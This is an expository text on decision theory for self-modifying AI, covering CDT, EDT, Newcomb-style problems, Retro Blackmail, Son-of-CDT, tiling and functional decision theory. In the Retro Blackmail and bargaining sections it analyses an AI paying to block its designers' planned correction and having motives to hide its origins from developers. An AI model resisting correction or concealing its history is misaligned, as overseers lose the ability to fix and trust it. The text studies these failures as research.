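These beliefs can fit together. Suppose Mary thinks there is a 10% chance that she will shoot. If she does, she gives the shot a 20% chance of hitting. If she doesn't, she thinks a shot would have had a 90% chance. Overall, she gives a shot a 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 83% chance of hitting:

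CDT value of shooting: 0.83 × 10 + 0.17 × (−10) = 6.6

EDT value of shooting: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6

A CDT agent shoots, and an EDT agent doesn't. Egan thinks the CDT agent goes wrong because it ignores the evidence its act provides. Ignoring that evidence is also why it gets the gum case right. He concludes that both theories fail and wishes he had another to offer.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against CDT, and that anyone not already persuaded by Newcomb's problem shouldn't be persuaded by them. Egan's cases differ from Newcomb's problem in a way that matters for possible repairs to CDT. An agent that takes both of Newcomb's boxes doesn't regret its choice when it learns what it has chosen, because taking both still looks better than taking one, but Mary regrets her shot at once, before she sees whether it has hit.

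### Repairs that keep the theory causal

One repair is to allow only ratifiable acts, which are those that still look best to the agent once it is sure it will take them. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. Pressing Paul's button, shooting Alfred and buying either of the seller's boxes are not, but neither are the alternatives, so in these cases the agent has no allowed act. If Mary is sure she won't shoot, she thinks a shot would have a 90% chance of hitting, so she wants to shoot. If the buyer is sure he won't buy, he expects both boxes to be full, so he wants to buy one.

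If the buyer chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, and she has filled one of the two, he makes 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. But ordinary CDT never requires him to toss the coin, because it never ranks a random choice above the better of the two boxes. If one box always held an extra cent, he might well prefer that box and not toss the coin.

Even if the seller cannot predict how the coin will land, she may be able to predict that the buyer will toss it, and leave both boxes empty if so. No option is then ratifiable. If she can instead watch him and remove the money when she sees a coin, tossing it causes the boxes to be empty, so a CDT agent chooses without the coin and loses money as before.

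Other causalists change how the agent deliberates, so that Mary updates her beliefs about hitting as she becomes more inclined to shoot. If r is her probability of shooting, a shot would hit with probability 0.2r + 0.9(1 − r). She leans further towards shooting until the chance of hitting falls to a half, at r = 4/7, or about 57%. Shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0 to her. Schwarz discusses the idea that in such cases a decision theory should recommend a state of indecision instead of an act.

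Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, uses this idea to answer Oesterheld and Conitzer. He objects that they judge the boxes by the buyer's beliefs before deliberation, whereas the option chosen should look best by the buyer's beliefs at the moment of choice. He argues that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent, who declines to buy and makes nothing.

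This depends on how the machine's code resolves its indecision. If the code is deterministic and the seller has read it, she knows which box the machine will buy. Schwarz accepts that there is then no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He thinks it is intuitively better not to buy, but can understand someone who says that rationality permits and forbids nothing here. The programmer must still make the machine output something. To hide the choice from the seller, the programmer would need a source of random numbers that outsiders can't read or predict. Even that wouldn't stop the seller who empties the boxes when she expects a random choice.

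Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more cautious repair, in which the buyer keeps a set of probability estimates for the boxes' contents instead of a single one, and judges each option by the estimate that makes it look worst. On one estimate box 1 is probably empty, and on another box 2 is, so he buys neither. A buyer who reasons this way still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he could miss good opportunities. If a stranger had filled one of the boxes for reasons the buyer knew nothing about, he might refuse to buy either, though choosing one by a coin toss would earn $0.50 on average.

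The agent could also follow the plan it would have committed to at some earlier time. On Monday, planning to buy nothing on either day is clearly better than planning to pay the $0.20, so the agent avoids the certain loss. However, if the agent starts planning after the seller's forecast, it will still plan to buy a box. The result depends on when the planning starts, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show how arbitrary that can be. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If it follows the plan it would have made at its first decision, it takes one box. If it had no decision to make about the peppermint, its first decision would come after the forecast, and it would take both boxes.

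The table shows what each repair does in the four kinds of case:

| Repair | Copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Counterfactual Blackmail | Two-box sale | Egan's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only ratifiable acts | Defects | Pays | No permitted act without an unpredictable coin | Rules out both acts |
| Deliberate until stable | Defects | Pays | Profits if its indecision ends unpredictably | Stays undecided and may press or shoot |
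| Judge each act by its worst estimate | Defects | Pays | Declines | Neither presses nor shoots |
| Follow an earlier plan | Cooperates if the plan predates the copying | Refuses if the plan predates the forecast | Declines if the plan predates the forecast | No help |

The first three repairs can't help against the copy or the blackmailer because they keep the dominance principle, under which an agent should take an act that is better than the others however the facts it can't affect turn out. Defecting against the copy and paying the blackmailer are both such acts. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues that CDT's deeper fault is its incomplete account of what depends on a choice.

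### Whether these cases only reward irrationality

A causalist can also keep CDT unchanged and argue that the test is at fault. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Gibbard and Harper say that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis gave much the same answer to the question "Why ain'cha rich?", and Schwarz also thinks the people who leave with a million have mostly chosen irrationally.

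Joyce describes two people who face Newcomb's problem. Irene refuses the $1,000 and gets $1 million, while Rachel takes it and gets only the $1,000. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse. Rachel admits that she does, but says she is wishing for the options Irene had. She explains that the psychologist had already classed her as someone who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get, and she took it.

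Yudkowsky agrees that some problems are unfair. In his Alphabetical Box, the prize goes only to agents that choose an option because it comes first alphabetically. An agent that makes the same choice by calculating its consequences gets nothing, but this is no evidence against its reasoning. He wants a test for unfairness that doesn't depend on which theory the judge prefers, and he bases it on what someone needs to know about an agent to compute its payoff.

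In an action-determined problem, the payoff depends on no facts about the agent except the acts it has already performed. Choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill on a table is an example. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would choose at some point in the problem, even before it has chosen, but on nothing else about the agent. Newcomb's problem meets this condition if the predictor is equally reliable about every agent, since the payoff is then the same whether an agent takes one box because of a theory or a superstition. In an algorithm-dependent problem, such as the Alphabetical Box, the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its choice.

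Yudkowsky considers decision-determined problems fair, because any agent can get the best available payoff by making the right choice, whatever its reason. Unlike Newcomb's problem, the gum case is not decision-determined, because the death rate depends on the agent's genes as well as its choice. CDT agents do as well as possible on action-determined problems. On other problems, they can stick with their choice even when they know in advance that agents who choose differently will do better.

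Small details can change how a problem should be classified. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that the wording of Newcomb's problem varies between authors. Nozick's original predictor left the box empty if she expected the agent to decide by tossing a coin. As Yudkowsky points out, this makes the payoff depend on how the agent chooses. The same objection applies to the seller who empties her boxes when the buyer tosses a coin, unless tossing the coin counts as one of his options. It doesn't apply to her original offer, where she forecasts only which box he will buy.

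Yudkowsky also answers the complaint that only an eccentric would set such tests, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a man stranded in a desert. A driver can rescue him at a cost of $20 in food and petrol, but will do so only if she expects him to pay her $100 when they get home. She is a good judge of faces. If the man is a CDT agent, he won't pay, because once he is home paying brings him no benefit. The driver sees this and leaves him behind. She is entirely selfish and has no wish to reward irrational people.

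In ordinary life, a CDT agent rescued from the desert might pay as promised to protect his reputation, since keeping one promise can cause people to trust the next. This incentive exists only if people judge him by his record. If they judge him directly, by his face or his source code, concern for his reputation gives him no causal reason to be honest now. The incentive also disappears when everyone knows how many dealings remain. Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem five times. It will take both boxes in the fifth round, and a good predictor knows this regardless of the agent's earlier choices. Taking one box in the fourth round therefore gains the agent nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

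A causalist can still reject parts of this argument. She can say that a fair test of an act should count only what the act can affect, which again limits fair tests to action-determined problems. She can add that, by Yudkowsky's standard, an agent should leave the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are transparent. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd, as did Arntzenius, but Yudkowsky accepts it. She can also point out that real cases are rarely purely decision-determined, since some honest people blush and some liars sincerely believe they will pay. Yudkowsky concedes this too. He says he hasn't shown that CDT is irrational, only that an agent that uses it, expects such problems and cares about the results would want to use a different decision theory.

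A CDT program would lose as much money even if these replies are correct. A designer can agree with Joyce about what Rachel should do and still prefer to build an AI like Irene.

### Which part of the machine acts

CDT requires a causal graph with a single node for the act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this node is harder to place when the agent runs on several machines. Suppose three servers run the same deterministic code on the same input, and a controller carries out a step if most of them vote for it. The step is worth 100, and each vote in favour uses electricity worth 1.

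If the designer treats a single server's vote as the act, the do-operator changes that vote and holds the other two fixed. The other two servers always agree with each other, so the third vote never changes the result. A vote in favour then seems only to lower the payoff by 1. Every server therefore votes against, and the machine gets 0 instead of the 100 − 3 = 97 it would have got if all three had voted in favour.

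If she treats the controller's output as the act, the do-operator deletes the arrows from the votes to the controller. The calculation then includes the benefit of the step but not the electricity, because the servers use it before the controller acts. The machine would approve a step worth 2 even though the three votes for it cost 3. Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar worry about an agent that might overheat because some of its options take more computation than others. A graph that represents the choice as a single event, with no detail about the transistors, may omit that heat.

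The designer would get the right answer by changing all three votes together and counting their cost. But in the graph the votes are separate and none causes another, and nothing in CDT requires her to treat them as one act. A tester can place the act at different points in the graph to see whether the recommendation changes. She would have to repeat the check whenever the AI added a server or moved to new hardware, which a self-improving AI might do often.

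## What a self-modifying agent turns its decision theory into

A self-improving AI that started with a faulty decision theory would use that theory to compare possible replacements. So although it could rewrite its decision theory, it might not replace the faulty one before the fault did much harm.

Yudkowsky calls a decision theory reflectively inconsistent if agents that use it wish they had a different one, and reflectively consistent if they would not choose to replace it. CDT is reflectively inconsistent on Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the predictor makes its forecast will add an exception that makes it take one box.

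A useless theory can pass the test. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. It would do badly at almost everything, but when it has to choose between alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory, it picks alphabetical and stays as it is. This choice depends only on the names, so a programmer could get the agent to switch by offering something called aardvark theory. A CDT agent that valued causal reasoning more than any sum of money would also pass for a bad reason, because it would refuse to add the exception and feel no regret.

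A good theory can also fail the test. Suppose a superintelligence can read an agent's thoughts and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes alphabetically. An agent that maximises expected utility would temporarily rewrite itself to reason that way, and Yudkowsky would think less of one that didn't. He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only on decision-determined problems, where the payoff depends on what the agent would choose and not on how it reaches the choice.

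He also admits knowing of no general way to calculate the expected utility of one decision algorithm compared with another, so the test has to be run one problem at a time. A CDT agent prefers the one-box exception to its present code, but it might prefer some third algorithm to both.

### Rewriting before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy to work out what a CDT agent would choose. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 1 each. At t=1 the agent may rewrite itself. At t=2 someone copies it. At t=3 each of the two programs may rewrite itself, and at t=4 they play each other once.

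At t=1, a rewrite changes the code that is about to be duplicated. Becoming a cooperator therefore causes both programs to cooperate, and the agent gets 2. If it stays as it is, both programs defect and it gets 1. CDT recommends the rewrite, and the agent would give up anything less than 1 unit of utility to make it.

Suppose the agent misses that chance. At t=3 there are two programs, and neither can affect the other, so each calculates that it will get 1 unit more by staying a defector, just as it would by defecting in the game itself. Each program rejects the change that the agent would have given up some utility to make at t=1, and each gets 1 unit. They would have got 2 units each if both had accepted the change.

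Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen under each option. At t=1 the agent can affect the behaviour of both programs. By t=3 it holds the other program's behaviour fixed, so its optimization target has changed even though its preferences are the same.

If the rewrite at t=1 only added an instruction to cooperate at t=4, and the program still used CDT to decide about further rewrites, the program would delete the instruction at t=3 to gain the extra unit. The agent at t=1 can foresee this, so it would choose a rewrite that also governs all its later rewrites.

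### Son-of-CDT

In general, a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t would make itself choose from then on whatever looks best by causal reasoning as of time t. Yudkowsky and others call the resulting theory Son-of-CDT. An agent using this theory evaluates each choice by asking what committing to it at time t would have caused.

*Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, applies this to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines the successor, the successor takes one box, because the original agent's decision to build a one-boxer causes her to fill box B. If she examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would build, the successor takes both boxes, because nothing the agent does when it rewrites itself could affect her forecast. She foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the successor gets $1,000.

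The successor's choice depends on when the predictor obtained the agent's code, not on when she made her prediction. If she steals the code on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and she fills the boxes on Wednesday using the stolen copy, the successor still takes both boxes.

It may not know which version she read. Let s be the probability that a perfect predictor used the successor's own code. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $999,000 if she did and loses $1,000 if she used the old code:

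Expected gain from taking one box = $999,000 × s − $1,000 × (1 − s) = $1,000,000 × s − $1,000

This is positive when s is above 0.1%, so with these prizes the successor takes both boxes only if it is almost certain that she used the old code. When less is at stake, it needs to be more confident that she used the new code to take only one box. A tester could recognise Son-of-CDT by giving an agent the same problem twice and changing only which version of its code the predictor had read.

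Soares and Fallenstein argue that this defect can still matter after the old code goes out of date, because anyone who keeps a copy of the original code can put the agent into a Newcomblike problem that began before the rewrite.

### Retro Blackmail

Their example is Retro Blackmail, which has the same virus, $100 million demand and $150 million losses as Counterfactual Blackmail. The researcher again releases the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay, but now she has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI can rewrite itself after she obtains the code and before she decides whether to release the virus. It knows the whole situation, and her prediction accounts for a possible rewrite.

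An AI that used this chance to make itself refuse all such demands would lose nothing, because the researcher would learn from the original code that the AI would make this change, and she would not release the virus.

A CDT agent leaves itself unchanged. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy, and that its own choice has no effect on what the copy would do. It sees four possible outcomes:

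| | Copy would make itself refuse | Copy would stay as it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes itself refuse | No virus, loses nothing | Virus activates, loses $150m |
| AI stays as it is | No virus, loses nothing | Pays $100m |

If the AI modifies itself to refuse, it gains nothing in the first column and loses an extra $50 million in the second, so it stays as it is. The copy runs the same code and also stays as it is, so the researcher releases the virus and collects her money.

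The example only works if the researcher allows for the rewrite, because if she didn't know it was possible, she would expect payment and release the virus whatever the AI did. She must also rely on the original code. If she checked the AI's current version before deciding, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to refuse, because doing so would cause her to hold back. She doesn't need to be a perfect predictor, since refusing is the better policy once her accuracy exceeds 60%, as in Counterfactual Blackmail.

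Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent would refuse to protect itself even if it got the chance before the blackmailer stole the code. Once the AI is running, nothing it does can affect how a copy of its original code would behave. Every rule that CDT would choose as a replacement therefore also recommends paying. The AI's designer, however, can affect what a blackmailer will find, because she writes the original code.

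A CDT agent may even pay to avoid the repair. Suppose its programmers are about to install the refusal themselves, and let r be the probability the agent assigns to the copy avoiding the repair. If the copy would avoid it, the virus is coming, and a repaired AI will lose $150 million instead of paying the blackmailer $100 million. The agent therefore expects the repair to cost it 50r million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein note that, depending on how the designer draws the causal graph, r can consistently equal 1. In that case, the agent avoids the repair and correctly believes that the copy would too. It would pay $49 million to prevent the repair and think it had saved $1 million. It would then pay the blackmailer, losing $149 million in all, while an AI that welcomed the repair would have lost nothing.

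For the designer of a seed AI, this resistance may be worse than the lost money. She might plan to correct the decision theory after switching the system on, but the system in this example would pay to stop her, spending an amount equal to a third of the damage she fears.

### What an EDT agent becomes

Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT is unstable in a similar way, for similar reasons. Yudkowsky gives an example called Newcomb's Soda. Volunteers in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose an ice cream. The first soda creates a craving for chocolate and the second a craving for vanilla, but the drinkers can't detect these cravings by introspection. Everyone who drank the first soda will receive $1 million. Anyone who eats vanilla will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

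After drinking, an EDT agent takes its choice as evidence of which soda it had:

Chocolate ice cream: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla ice cream: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

The agent eats chocolate. Before it drinks, however, its plans give no evidence about the random assignment, which hasn't happened yet, so a commitment to vanilla is worth $501,000 and a commitment to chocolate $500,000. It would therefore pay up to $1,000 to make itself eat vanilla. The tickle defence can't help, because the agent can't notice the craving.

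By the reasoning that leads to Son-of-CDT, an EDT agent would rewrite itself to follow whichever plan was the best news at the time of the rewrite, and its successor would keep to that plan. This successor differs from Son-of-CDT. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent that can bind itself to future acts still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because it is too late to affect the forecast. An EDT agent binds itself to taking one box, because doing so is evidence that she predicted it would.

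The same difference appears in Retro Blackmail. If an EDT agent modifies itself to refuse payment, that is evidence that the copy would do the same, in which case the virus is never released. If it doesn't modify itself, it expects to pay $100 million. It therefore accepts this repair, which a CDT agent would pay to avoid. However, the EDT agent must have the chance to modify itself before it learns that the virus has been released. After that, refusing would mean losing $150 million, so it would pay.

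The EDT agent's successor may keep other faults. In the gum case, the gene is there from the start. If it affects the agent's long-term plans as well as its momentary choices, a plan to chew is already bad news when the agent rewrites itself, and the successor will go without gum. For a computer with a manufacturing fault, the equivalent would be a successor that never requests extra cooling. The table compares what the two successors do:

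| Problem | Son-of-CDT | EDT agent's successor |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, forecast from the successor's code | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast from the original code | Takes both | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's Soda, rewrite before drinking | Eats vanilla | Eats vanilla |
| Retro Blackmail, rewrite before any virus | Pays | Refuses |
| Gum case, gene also affects plans | Chews | Doesn't chew |

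Two agents with the same preferences and the same facts could therefore improve themselves into permanently different agents, and each would be satisfied with the result.

### Bargaining with Son-of-CDT

Yudkowsky thinks a rival could take nearly everything from Son-of-CDT in ordinary bargaining, without the virus that a blackmailer needs. In a 2018 online discussion, he gave the ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes a split of $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing.

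The proposer is a CDT agent, and the responder uses a logical decision theory (LDT). LDT is Yudkowsky's name for a family of theories that treat a choice as the output of an algorithm and count that output's effects on everyone who has predicted it. The responder predictably rejects any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent treats this policy as fixed, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent.

Suppose the CDT agent considers escaping by building a successor that never offers more than $5. It predicts that the LDT agent would keep rejecting those offers anyway, leaving the successor with nothing. A compliant successor would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds that instead. The LDT agent has already worked this out by simulating the CDT agent's reasoning, which is why its demand is safe. The CDT agent can't see that its reasoning made the demand worth adopting, because none of its physical acts connects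 the two. Yudkowsky concludes that its descendants will stay exploitable however often they redesign themselves.

Michael Cohen, arguing the other side, asked why the agent couldn't make itself unexploitable before any rival existed. Son-of-CDT does do well against anyone who predicts its behavior from its new code. But Yudkowsky answered that the LDT agent responds to the computation that designed the new code, not to the code itself, and makes the same demand of whatever that computation builds.

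Cohen then objected that the LDT agent has no clear way to tell who counts as a successor. Successors can't include every agent created after a CDT agent has existed, because some humans have reasoned causally and everybody would then count. He asked whether an LDT system would also get one cent if its human creator had a causalist ancestor. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, which CDT agents would tend to build and which is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen answered that what a CDT agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. If the LDT agent would treat even one possible successor fairly, the CDT agent will build that one, and if the LDT agent would treat none of them fairly, it will again mistreat everybody.

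Cohen's dilemma shows how much the argument depends on ancestry. The LDT agent has to reject a $5 offer from a CDT agent's descendant but accept the same offer from an agent that behaves identically and has a different origin. Rejecting the offer costs the LDT agent $5, and the policy benefits it only if CDT agents foresee the policy and give in. Each side must therefore be able to predict the other.

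The LDT agent must also know where the other agent came from. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a successor could hide its history, either by pretending it had always used LDT or by leaving its origin uncertain. Suppose a proposer either gives in to a demand for $9.99 or offers $5 and never more, and let y be the probability that it gives in. Making the demand earns 9.99y dollars on average, while the alternative is a sure $5, so the demand is better only if y is above about 50%. A successor that really had modified itself never to offer more than $5 would therefore be safe from the demand if the LDT agent thought it had at most a 50% chance of giving in.

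A CDT agent has causal reasons to hide its history, because deleting records changes what others will believe. A seed AI would find this difficult if its developers had published its design or kept its logs. The developers might also be uneasy about a system with a motive to conceal its origins. Yudkowsky's argument is informal, and these objections leave it unclear how often an LDT agent could carry out the threat. But the objections don't remove the weakness in Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer already has the code.

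### Whether wanting to change is a fault

Causalists can accept most of this and still deny that the agent has reasoned badly. The agent values the two rewrites differently because a rewrite at t=1 causes two programs to cooperate, while one at t=3 causes only one to. The philosopher Simon Burgess explained in 2004 that CDT recommends paying for the chance to commit to certain acts. Joyce's Rachel likewise envies Irene's options without regretting her own choice.

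Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who rejects CDT, also sees a limit to arguments from self-modification. If a powerful being offers a large enough reward, it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything, including someone with false beliefs about geography, but that doesn't make the beliefs true. Anyone who uses an agent's wish to change itself as evidence against its decision theory therefore has to say which changes and which problems count.

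Yudkowsky tries to do this by looking only at outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box because of an earlier resolution gets the same amount as one that decides on the spot. An agent that pays to decide early therefore gets only what a better rule would have given it without the payment. A causalist will answer that the early decision causes the million and the late one doesn't. But in Newcomb's Soda, an evidentialist can make a similar excuse by saying that the late decision is evidence about the soda and the early one isn't. A causalist who finds that excuse weak needs a reason to accept their own.

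The philosopher Brian Skyrms generalized the question in 1982 by asking which decision rules would recommend themselves. Meacham makes this precise. He uses the rule under test, together with the agent's beliefs and preferences, to rank complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem. The rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. He excludes agents that expect to forget things, change their preferences or give in to temptation, because they have good reasons to distrust their later selves whatever rule they use.

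Even so, EDT and CDT both fail. When Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent takes both and usually gets $1,000. By EDT's own standard, a strategy of leaving the $1,000 behind is much better.

CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple, which involves no prediction. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece she eats gives her utility equal to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better by accepting each offer. She therefore eats the whole apple and ends up with −9, while a strategy of stopping after 100 pieces would have given her almost 1.

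Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who discussed this case in 2004, blame Eve's bad result on her inability to bind herself. The general idea, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This principle would suit a self-modifying AI, which can bind itself by rewriting its code. Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that an agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and that doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. He accepts that a theory isn't at fault for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some rules do avoid these results, such as the rule that an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do.

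Even if he is wrong about this, the principle wouldn't help a CDT agent against predictions made from its original code, because the agent loses in those cases whether or not it can bind itself.

### Which properties a successor keeps

A designer would like to prove in advance that the features she cares about will survive an AI's changes to itself. Researchers study this problem under the name "tiling", because the features should repeat from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats an agent as a series of moments, each of which makes a single decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to change the later one in any of a specified set of ways. A set of properties tiles if the earlier moments trust the later ones even when the available modifications could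 remove those properties.

A property usually tiles only if other properties tile with it. For example, if the argument that an AI will keep its safeguards depends on how the AI forms beliefs, its way of forming beliefs must also persist. A property that tiles can still be undesirable. Son-of-CDT should tile, because the CDT agent chose it to prevent any further change, but each new version would keep paying retro-blackmailers.

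Early work on tiling studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of axioms strong enough to describe its own proofs can't prove that everything it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same axioms. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximise expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

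CDT doesn't tile, since a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would rather change its decision theory. Demski and colleagues turn to updateless decision theory, which judges options by the agent's starting beliefs instead of by what it has since observed. In one version, the agent makes a single choice of policy, which assigns an act to every observation it might make. They assume that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes rewriting, another behaves identically and rewrites nothing. A robot could pretend to solder its circuits and then act as though it had. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

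They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single choice has no later decisions to trust. A powerful AI will have to reconsider what to do in new situations, and its earlier self can't know exactly what it will decide. A useful theorem has to show that the earlier self can trust those decisions anyway.

In the other version, the agent chooses its response to one observation at a time, and can get stuck making a worse choice. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press when it makes the second, though it knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other press is red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red once q exceeds two-thirds. Both presses can then stay red, earning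 $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself, so any proof that it wouldn't must assume that cases like this don't arise.

With that assumption and several others, Demski and colleagues prove that the second kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself either. It needs to know only that it will choose its later acts by the same rule, not which acts they will be. But in the proof, each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, whereas a seed AI could change far more about itself. The researchers expect they can relax this limit but not remove it, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

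The proof also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choices as accurately as if it already knew what they would be. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. It describes its results as mathematical sketches and has no such theorem yet for an agent with limited time to think.

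## Deciding as an algorithm whose output appears in several places

A blackmailer who holds an AI's original code can profit from a CDT agent because the agent treats its own choice and its copy's choice as separate events. But the two choices can't differ, since both come from running the same code on the same input. The first proposed replacement for CDT takes this into account. When the agent considers an act, it supposes that its decision algorithm returns that act everywhere the algorithm is computed, including inside a predictor's model of the agent.

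Researchers call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, because the agent supposes that an algorithm returns an output it may not return. Yudkowsky built timeless decision theory (TDT) on this idea in 2010, and Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with finding it independently. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later version.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but hasn't worked out the answer. She knows it is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks the two are equally likely. No signal can pass between the calculators in time, but she should still expect both to show the same number.

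An ordinary causal graph can't represent what she believes. If two things are correlated and neither affects the other, the graph must include a common cause, such as the factory that made both calculators. But she already knows the exact state of each machine, so knowing about the factory adds no information, and the graph treats the two displays as independent. It gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. Someone who trusted that figure would pay 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 in this event, and would lose the 10 cents unless a calculator malfunctioned.

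Yudkowsky adds a node for the calculation's result, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about what the calculation returns, not a physical cause. With this node in her model, she can't treat 678 × 987 as having two different answers. An agent can represent its own decision in the same way.

### Newcomb's problem and the gum case

Suppose Andy is a mind that runs on a computer, so other people can copy him. At 7 am the predictor copies Andy and runs the copy through Newcomb's problem. She puts the million in box B if the copy takes only that box. At 8 am the original Andy makes his own choice.

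In the TDT diagram, Andy's state at 7 am has arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's choice at 8 am. A separate node, the output of Andy's decision algorithm, has arrows to the same two choices. The copy's choice has an arrow to the contents of box B. Those contents and Andy's choice determine how much money he gets.

Under CDT, Andy supposes that only his 8 am choice changes, so box B stays as it was. Under TDT, he supposes that the algorithm's output changes, and he takes one box because that output earns him more. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills box B, and Andy leaves with $1 million. If the output is "both boxes", the copy takes both, box B is empty, and Andy gets $1,000.

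Yudkowsky points out that a causalist oddly treats his own choice in Newcomb's problem as an exception. When the causalist watches other people play, he uses the link between their choices and the contents of the boxes, and correctly predicts that one-boxers will find the million. He removes that link when his own turn comes, whereas TDT uses the same diagram for every player, including the one deciding.

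TDT also makes forecasts that a tester can check. In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent expects $1,000 from taking both boxes, and it would get that amount if it tried this in a new round with a predictor able to foresee the change. A CDT agent expects to get nothing if it takes only box B, but under the same conditions it would find $1 million there.

An agent following the same procedure chews the gum. In Yudkowsky's version, people with the harmful gene run one decision algorithm and people without it run another. The gene has an arrow to the disease, and another to the act because it determines which algorithm controls the person's body. It has no arrow to the output of either algorithm, because that output is a mathematical fact, which a gene can't change any more than the factory can change 678 × 987.

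When an agent supposes that its algorithm returns "don't chew", its probability of having the gene therefore stays the same. The only difference is that everyone who runs the algorithm would lose the gum's protection, so the agent chews. Afterwards, it can accept that its choice was evidence of the gene. A TDT agent thus chews and still gets the million in Newcomb's problem, whereas an EDT agent that chews because of the tickle defence also takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

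The diagram is clear only when the predictor runs an exact copy. She might instead simulate Andy a thousand times, in rooms with differently coloured walls, find that he takes one box in 999 of them, and predict that the real Andy will too. Here Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the algorithm's output to the prediction and gives the prediction a chance of error. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc and doubts that causal graphs are the right tool for uncertainty about mathematics. He describes only the core of the decision procedure and leaves a formal statement for later.

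### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares supply a formula:

FDT value of a = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's set of probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. The node FDT(P, G, x) in the graph stands for the output of the agent's decision function on those inputs. The agent can include this node without knowing the output, and a standard theorem about computation shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. The do-operator acts on the function's output, rather than on the physical act as in CDT's formula. A CDT agent also updates its probabilities on what it has observed, whereas an FDT agent uses its observations only to determine which node the do-operator changes.

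FDT descends from TDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the earlier ideas that resemble it. Both theories change the output of a computation wherever it appears, but they treat observations differently. TDT, as researchers usually describe it, has the agent update its beliefs on what it sees before it compares options. An FDT agent doesn't make that update. If it sees a million dollars in a transparent box B, it asks what its function should return on seeing a full box, without assuming that the box is full.

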